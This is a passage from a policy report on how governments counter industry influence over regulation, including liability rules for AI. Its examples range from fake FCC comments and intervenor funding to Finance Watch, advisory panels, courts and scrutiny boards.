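Written comments can also mislead officials about who wrote them. In 2017 the FCC received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. About 18 million were fake, according to a New York attorney general's investigation reported in Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). beSpacific's *Fake Comments* describes one comment supporting repeal that was submitted in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

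The broadband industry paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments. A 19-year-old student produced another 7.7 million, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake*. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that both sides of the debate had fake support. Three marketing firms that worked on the industry's campaign agreed to pay $4.4 million. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud.

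The fake comments probably did little to change the rule directly, since mass campaigns have little measurable effect and the FCC's chairman already favoured repeal. But they could bury genuine comments and mislead politicians about public opinion. Investigators caught these fakes partly because they were crude. Farrell and Schneier warned in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that AI could write convincing fakes in large numbers, and the models available in 2026 can do this easily.

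Checking identities would have caught the dead man's comment, but it might also deter genuine commenters who fear their employers. Funding disclosure instead targets real people and organisations that appear independent but work for someone with a stake in the result. US agencies do not generally require commenters to name their funders. In 2013 the federal workplace safety agency asked people commenting on its silica dust rule to disclose who had paid for any research they submitted. Republican senators objected that this could discourage comments.

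The Supreme Court requires people who file amicus briefs to name outside funders, but an organisation does not have to name its own members who contributed. If agencies copied this rule, a trade association could ask for a liability shield without revealing which AI company had paid for the submission. A better rule would require the association to name any member that paid for a large share of the work. Officials would still have to judge the argument, because a study paid for by a company can be correct.

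### Seeing influence and reducing it

Disclosure reduces influence only if someone uses the information. In the coal case, the Environmental Defense Fund knew in advance about a meeting at which the coal industry would present new data. The group attended, questioned the industry's assumptions, and sent the EPA a detailed rebuttal two weeks later. The EPA still adopted an emissions ceiling that the group considered too weak, and the court upheld it.

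The financial industry dominated meetings on the Volcker Rule even though its representatives knew regulators were publishing logs of them. The imbalance might have been greater without the logs, but there are no comparable records from before the financial crisis to test this. Publicity has had a clearer effect on AI bills. After news reports, OpenAI withdrew its support for the Illinois shield and Anthropic promised to rewrite its federal draft. In both cases, critics could see the terms the company supported, which meeting logs don't include.

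A stricter limit on contacts could reduce influence directly, but companies might respond by sending more material through law firms, think tanks or friendly ministries. Researchers could use the Commission's reform to test for this. If companies held fewer meetings with heads of unit after January 2025 but more with junior staff or national governments, the rule mostly moved the contacts elsewhere. Researchers would also need meeting records from junior staff and national officials, but the rule does not require those officials to keep any.

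Meeting logs would be more useful if agencies also published their early drafts. A log can show that companies visited officials before a proposal, but readers would need the first draft to see what changed afterwards.

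## Funded opponents, balanced panels and outside review

A log of lobbying meetings is useful only if someone has the time and knowledge to answer what the companies said. Governments have sometimes paid groups to respond or given them seats on advisory panels. They have also let courts and other outside bodies check officials' reasoning.

### Paying participants at the Federal Trade Commission

In the second section's example, a presumption of causation was worth €30 to each of a million people, too little to justify an afternoon's work by any one of them. With a public subsidy, an organisation can do that work for all of them.

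In 1975, Congress allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to pay the legal fees, expert witnesses and other costs of people taking part in its rule-making. The FTC was the first major federal regulator with explicit power to do this, according to *Funding Public Participation in Agency Proceedings* (Boyer, 1981). Applicants had to represent an interest that mattered to a fair decision and would otherwise be inadequately represented. They also had to show that they couldn't afford to take part.

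The FTC had not asked for this power and struggled to organise its use. It put the Bureau of Consumer Protection in charge. The bureau's lawyers also drafted the proposed rules and argued for them at hearings, so critics suspected it of paying its supporters, even though a committee with members from other offices advised on the awards. The FTC did not publish detailed criteria until 1977, and a few groups that applied repeatedly received much of the money.

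By 1979, the programme had powerful critics. A newspaper columnist called it a "slush fund", and the US Chamber of Commerce accused the FTC of using taxpayers' money to "stack the record". FTC officials admitted that all seven groups they had funded in a dispute over advertising to children wanted some kind of regulation, though the groups disagreed about the remedy. The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, replied that the public also subsidised companies, which could deduct the cost of taking part from their taxable income.

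Boyer examined the programme's first four years using agency files, interviews, hearings and a survey of witnesses. Funded participants performed as competently as the others, but Boyer could not establish whether they had changed any final rule, because there was no objective measure of influence. Boyer attributed part of the controversy to Congress, which had not made clear whether it wanted technical expertise or the views of ordinary people. These goals may require different participants, because a customer cheated by a funeral home may be unable to read an industry cost study, and an economist who can find the study's errors may not represent anyone.

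ACUS, which had paid for Boyer's research, advised the FTC to keep most of its existing practice. In 1980, Congress let the programme continue but limited each participant to $75,000 per rule and $50,000 a year, and reserved a quarter of the fund for small businesses. The payments effectively stopped within a few years, and Congress repealed the FTC's power to make them in 1994. Although the evaluation had not found the programme useless, the programme depended on money from Congress, and the companies that resented it could lobby Congress to end it.

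### Paying consumer groups in California

California's programme for utility cases began in 1981 and still operates, probably in part because it doesn't need an annual budget from legislators. A consumer group that takes part in a case before the state's utilities commission can claim its costs afterwards if it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision and could not easily have afforded to take part. The utility usually pays, then recovers the money from its customers.

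The California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013) found that the commission had awarded $25.5 million for 337 claims between 2008 and 2012, and that ten groups received 84% of the money. The largest recipient in recent years, The Utility Reform Network (TURN), received $24.8 million between 2020 and early 2024. Its 12 lawyers and five policy analysts work on about 100 cases in a typical year.

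The commission's own decisions suggest that customers get good value. In one rate case, it estimated that a group had saved them $354 million, and paid the group $784,000. Such estimates can overstate a group's contribution, because several parties often argue for the same reduction. The annual report for a similar programme in Michigan credits two groups with $124 million each for the same electricity case, so adding the figures would count that saving twice. But the two groups' grants for the case totalled about $151,000, so even if they deserved credit for only 1% of the saving, that share would be worth eight times what they were paid.

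Payment in California is slow. The law gives the California Public Utilities Commission 75 days to decide a claim, but it met that deadline for only 6% of the claims in the audit. Its list of pending claims, *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026), shows that in August 2026 staff still had an $18,585 claim from November 2024.

*Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026) reports that some groups borrow at 9–10% while they wait for their awards. The review was written for the Environmental Defense Fund, which helps communities take part in such cases. At 10%, a loan of $100,000 for 20 months costs about $17,000 in interest. The commission pays interest on late awards, but at a much lower rate. Delays therefore favour established groups, even though one purpose of the programme is to bring in people who can't afford to take part.

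Paying groups after a proceeding may also affect what they ask for. Illinois originally paid a group only if the commission adopted at least one of the group's findings. Under a rule like that, a group with a 20% chance of winning an unpopular argument would lose, on average, 80 cents of every dollar it spends making the argument. It is safer to make an argument that the commissioners already find attractive. Illinois has since dropped the requirement.

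More than half of the 13 states with such programmes now decide on grants in advance. Maine switched to this method in 2024, but only one group had applied by May 2026. Money is evidently not the only obstacle. Several officials and advocates told Westbrook and colleagues that newcomers also struggle with the court-like procedure.

California pays for similar work in insurance cases, where the dispute over who benefits is sharper. Insurance Journal reported that Consumer Watchdog received nearly all the money in 2025, $1.43 million. New rules require recipients to disclose their funders and possible conflicts of interest, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara’s landmark transparency and accountability reforms now in effect* (2026). Consumer Watchdog's *Lara’s New Rules Threaten Voter-Enacted Rights to Challenge Insurance Rates* objects that the state's insurance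 commissioner could now refuse to pay the group after it had done the work. The group claims to have saved policyholders more than $6 billion. The department credits its own staff with saving them $6.6 billion between 2019 and 2025, so both may be claiming some of the same savings.

These programmes deal with electricity and insurance prices, but they can indirectly affect liability law. In 2026, California's power companies campaigned for a bill to limit what their shareholders pay for wildfires the companies cause. TURN's director, Mark Toney, called a permanent cap "completely unacceptable" and said that customers' liability needed a cap too. The campaign appears to have failed, though nothing shows that TURN's opposition was the reason. The state does not pay TURN to lobby legislators, but it helps TURN employ specialists who can respond when companies ask for a liability cap.

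AI has no equivalent source of money, because developers are not monopolies whose prices a commission sets. In Indiana, a utility put $3 million into a trust as part of a legal settlement over an abandoned nuclear plant, and the trust now pays for consumer advocacy, mostly from its investment income. A state that settled a lawsuit with an AI company could set up a similar trust to pay for advocacy on behalf of people harmed by AI.

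### Finance Watch

The European Union funds permanent organisations instead of individual cases. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Parliament wanted an expert group that could answer the banking lobby, and in 2012 the Commission began paying grants to Finance Watch, a new association in Brussels. It also funded BETTER FINANCE, which represents small investors and pension savers. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation report of the Union programme to support specific activities* (2020), Finance Watch received about €2.7 million and BETTER FINANCE about €1.1 million from 2017 to 2019.

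Finance Watch had 13 employees, and its members included trade unions, charities and academics. It answered consultations, sat on the Commission's expert groups and suggested amendments to draft laws. Legislators adopted some of the two organisations' amendments to a law on pan-European pensions. The Commission acknowledged that nobody can attribute a piece of EU legislation to one organisation's advocacy, but concluded that the programme had generally met its aims.

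This is weak evidence of influence, because the Commission was evaluating its own programme and most of the documents came from the two groups. Its contractor also surveyed 179 people and organisations, including the groups' own members. The evaluation does show that officials and others in the field thought the groups' work was good, which is more than critics of the FTC's programme would have conceded.

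The harder problem is that the groups depend on the Commission's money. According to Mondaq's *EU Regulation Proposal for Program to Enhance Consumer and End User Protection*, EU grants could cover up to 60% of eligible costs, so the groups had to find other money, but an evaluation of the pilot found that neither had attracted stable funding elsewhere. A group that gets more than half its budget from the Commission might hesitate to criticise it. The Commission thought that no other organisation would fill the gap if the grants ended. The funding has continued, and BETTER FINANCE (2025) welcomed another favourable evaluation.

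A grant of €1 million a year could fund an AI liability group modelled on Finance Watch. That is less than 1% of the €151 million that large technology companies declare spending on EU lobbying. Funding one such group would probably be more useful than spreading the same money over many small ones, because the subject requires people who understand both AI systems and the national rules of evidence.

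### Whether companies can capture their opponents

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups much more than money. A group would see all the information the regulator has, sit in on its negotiations with companies, and have the same right to take violators to court. A company that had won over the regulator would also have to win over the group, which could expose a bad deal or sue.

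A company can also win over the group with donations, jobs or the flattery of being consulted. Ayres and Braithwaite answered that the group's seat should be contestable. If rival groups can compete for the seat, a group that becomes too friendly with industry risks losing it.

Competition of this kind has been limited. Ten groups received most of California's utility money, and one received nearly all its insurance money. The insurance regulator points out that Consumer Watchdog joined a settlement that raised State Farm's home insurance prices by an average of 17%, and may claim payment for its work on the case. The group may have prevented a larger increase, so the settlement doesn't show that State Farm captured it.

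The regulator can also apply pressure by withholding money from its critics if it decides which groups get paid. In Wisconsin, advocates told Westbrook and colleagues that commissioners of different political leanings had disagreed on whether environmental groups represented the public interest. Michigan leaves the choice to an independent board whose members cannot have recent financial ties to utilities or belong to an organisation seeking money.

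Choosing who speaks for people not yet injured would also be difficult in AI liability. Trial lawyers know the law but gain from lawsuits, and a group funded by one AI developer might mainly oppose that developer's competitors. Wei and colleagues recommended independent funding and better access for civil society, but they based this on expert interviews and did not test whether either measure works.

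### Balance rules for advisory panels

Officials often appoint panels for technical advice, which gives companies a chance to shape a rule from inside the government. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires such panels to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and generally requires them to meet in public and keep minutes.

The Act does not say which points of view matter. A panel of five AI developers might disagree about open models and still include nobody who wants to make lawsuits easier for victims. Judges have been reluctant to decide the question. In 1989, the D.C. Circuit rejected a consumer group's complaint that a food safety committee had no consumer advocates. The judges gave different reasons, and one thought that courts had no workable standard for judging balance.

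Under the European Commission's 2016 rules, officials should seek balance on expert groups "as far as possible". Organisations that represent private interests must join the Transparency Register, and people appointed as independent experts must declare their interests. A panel of such experts, mostly law professors, advised the Commission on liability for new technologies in 2019. It recommended strict liability for operators of risky technology, such as AI-driven robots, in public places, and making it easier for victims to prove their claims. The panel's advice was not binding, and three years later the Commission deferred strict liability.

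Better evidence on conflicts of interest comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks panels of outside experts whether to approve drugs. A panel member with a financial stake generally needs a waiver, and in 2007 Congress limited how many waivers the FDA could grant. A 2006 study by Peter Lurie and colleagues found that at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings studied. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts would have reduced support for the drug at most meetings, but would not have changed the majority's verdict at any meeting.

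Genevieve Pham-Kanter found a more specific pattern in 2014. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had a 63% chance of voting in its favour, compared with 52% for members without ties. Members who also had ties to competing companies showed no such bias. This result is little reassurance for AI liability, because an adviser paid by three rival developers may have no reason to favour one over the others, but all three would benefit from a cap on damages.

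### Negotiated rule-making

Some US agencies go further and ask companies, public interest groups and other interested parties to write a proposed rule together. Supporters expected this to save time because people who had agreed on a text would not sue over it. Congress endorsed the practice in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

Cary Coglianese tested these expectations in the 1997 article *Assessing Consensus*. Negotiated rules at the EPA took about as long as the agency's other important rules. Half of the twelve negotiated rules faced court challenges, compared with about a quarter of the others. The sample is small, and agencies may have chosen to negotiate the rules they expected to cause trouble. Philip Harter, who had helped develop the method, disputed how Coglianese had measured the time and counted the lawsuits.

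Neither side's figures show whether the rules served the public better. A small victims' group might get more from a seat in the negotiations than from a written comment, because companies would need its agreement. But it would have to send someone to months of meetings, and if it can't afford to, the others may reach an agreement without it.

### California's report on frontier AI

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on regulating the most capable AI models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the group published a draft for comment in March 2025 and received over 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society. The mix of submissions was far more even than in the study of air pollution rules, where most comments came from industry.

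Some commenters argued that it was unfair to compare AI developers with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, because AI developers already published safety reports and organised outside testing. Others asked for stronger links between disclosure and accountability, and several doubted that California's government had enough technical expertise to regulate AI.

The final version, published in June, explains what changed in each chapter. It adds new evidence of risks, acknowledges that companies might challenge compulsory disclosure on free-speech grounds, and strengthens the criticism of rules that depend only on how much computing power a developer used. It also clarifies that the safe harbours it discusses are for outside researchers who test AI systems and "not AI companies". Without that clarification, a company could have cited the text in support of a liability shield.

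The explanation describes the changes but not who asked for them, because the group had promised not to identify individual respondents. A researcher therefore can't tell whether industry's comments had more effect than anyone else's. The numbers may also have been even partly because the stakes were low, since the group was giving advice and took no position on any bill. Companies might have sent far more comments on a draft liability law. Still, the method requires few resources, and a legislative committee could copy it by publishing a draft, inviting comments from each side, and explaining what it changed.

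### Courts that make agencies answer

The strongest reason for US agencies to take comments seriously is that courts can reject their rules if they don't. In 1977, a federal appeals court refused to enforce an FDA rule on smoked fish, partly because the agency had not answered a comment saying that its heating requirement would make whitefish impossible to sell. Courts have since struck down many rules for similar failures.

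Well-funded opponents can protect the public from a rollback that industry wants. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator had acted arbitrarily, because it had not even considered requiring airbags alone. The insurers had enough money to sue and good reason to want fewer injuries. Future victims of AI may not have such an ally unless insurers cover more AI accidents.

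Industry can use the same duty to answer comments against regulation. In 2024, the Supreme Court temporarily blocked an EPA plan to reduce smog that crosses state borders, because the agency had probably not adequately answered one concern in the comments. The challengers included several states, pipeline companies and power producers. This duty helps anyone who can find a weak point in a long rule and pay lawyers to pursue it. As Love found, it can also lead agencies to write careful replies without changing the policy.

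### Scrutiny boards and the European Ombudsman

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which includes European Commission officials and outside experts, questioned the Commission's reasons for not choosing strict liability in the AI Liability Directive. The Board can send an impact assessment back for more work.

The Board had much more effect on a law requiring large companies to look for human rights and environmental abuses in their supply chains, and allowing victims to sue over some failures. In 2021 it rejected the impact assessment twice, mainly because it saw too little evidence of the problem or of the need for such broad rules. The Commission eventually proposed a narrower law. Better evidence might have justified the original plan or shown that it was excessive. In the meantime, the demand for evidence favoured companies that preferred no law.

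Such a board is useful only if officials do the assessment. In February 2025, the Commission proposed weakening the same supply-chain law, partly by removing the EU-wide rule on when victims could sue. It prepared no impact assessment and gave its own departments about a day, over a weekend, to comment. In November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared this proposal and two other urgent ones, on migrant smuggling and farming. She found that the Commission had not properly justified or documented its departures from its own rules.

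The Ombudsman cannot cancel a proposal, and Parliament approved the supply-chain changes the following month. The finding came too late to help people who might have sued under the original law, but it may make officials more careful about claiming urgency next time.

### When only companies have the figures

Courts and boards usually ask officials to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs. This requirement can favor companies, because they often hold the figures and can choose which ones to supply.

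Suppose a presumption of causation would cost AI companies €5 million a year and prevent a quarter of the accidents their systems cause, each of which does €100,000 of damage. News reports describe 40 accidents a year, so the rule appears to prevent only €1 million of harm, less than it costs. But the companies' internal records show 400 accidents, which would mean the rule prevents €10 million of harm, twice its cost. The companies therefore have a strong incentive to send officials their compliance costs and withhold their accident records.

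A US court's decision on asbestos shows how demanding the test can become. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989 after ten years of work. Two years later, a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not properly calculated the costs and benefits of less burdensome alternatives, or the risks of the products that would replace asbestos. Manufacturers hold much of the information needed for these calculations. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement from the law in 2016.

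Requiring companies to report accidents before anyone proposes a liability rule could reduce this advantage. Bommasani and colleagues suggested compulsory reports from AI developers combined with voluntary reports from users. A scrutiny board could also adapt a rule from the new PLD, under which a court presumes a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence it should disclose. If companies refused to share their records, the board could let officials use the higher estimate of harm. Companies could still correct an exaggerated estimate by publishing the real numbers.

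### Which safeguards could work in a legislature

Most of the better-tested safeguards apply to agencies, but legislatures make most changes to liability law. Judges do not strike down a statute because a committee ignored a comment, and legislators would be unlikely to give them that power. Legislators can more easily pay for independent analysis. AB 61, a 2025 California bill, proposed that the state's advocate for utility customers publish estimates of what new energy programmes would cost those customers. A similar office could estimate what a liability shield would cost injured people before legislators voted on it.

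The table also includes contact rules and expiry dates. Its evidence ratings are judgements about whether a safeguard offsets industry influence, which is harder to show than whether it operates as planned.

| Safeguard | Strength of evidence | Could it apply to legislatures? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for work on individual cases | Moderate: large estimated savings in utility cases, with some double counting | Yes, with a fund for research and testimony |
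| Permanent funding for an expert group | Weak to moderate: good reviews, but no measured effect on laws | Yes, Finance Watch already works on EU bills |
| Formal role for public interest groups | Weak: mostly theory | Partly, through guaranteed places at hearings |
| Balance rules for panels | Weak: vague and hard to enforce | Yes, for commissions that advise on bills |
| Conflict rules for panels | Moderate on bias, weak on final decisions | Yes for advisers, harder for elected members |
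| Negotiated rule-making | Weak: disputed effects on time and lawsuits | Informally |
| Published draft with an account of changes | Weak: one AI case with low stakes | Yes, at little cost |
| Court-enforced duty to answer comments | Strong that it affects agencies, mixed on whom it helps | No |
| Scrutiny board | Mixed: improves reasoning but can favour inaction | Yes, as an independent office that analyses bills |
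| Ombudsman | Weak: exposes shortcuts but cannot reverse them | Only for the officials who prepare bills |
| Disclosure of industry contacts | Moderate for revealing access, weak for reducing influence | Yes, if members and their staff must keep records |
| Expiry dates | Mixed: nuclear terms improved, but renewal invites lobbying | Yes, in the text of a liability limit |
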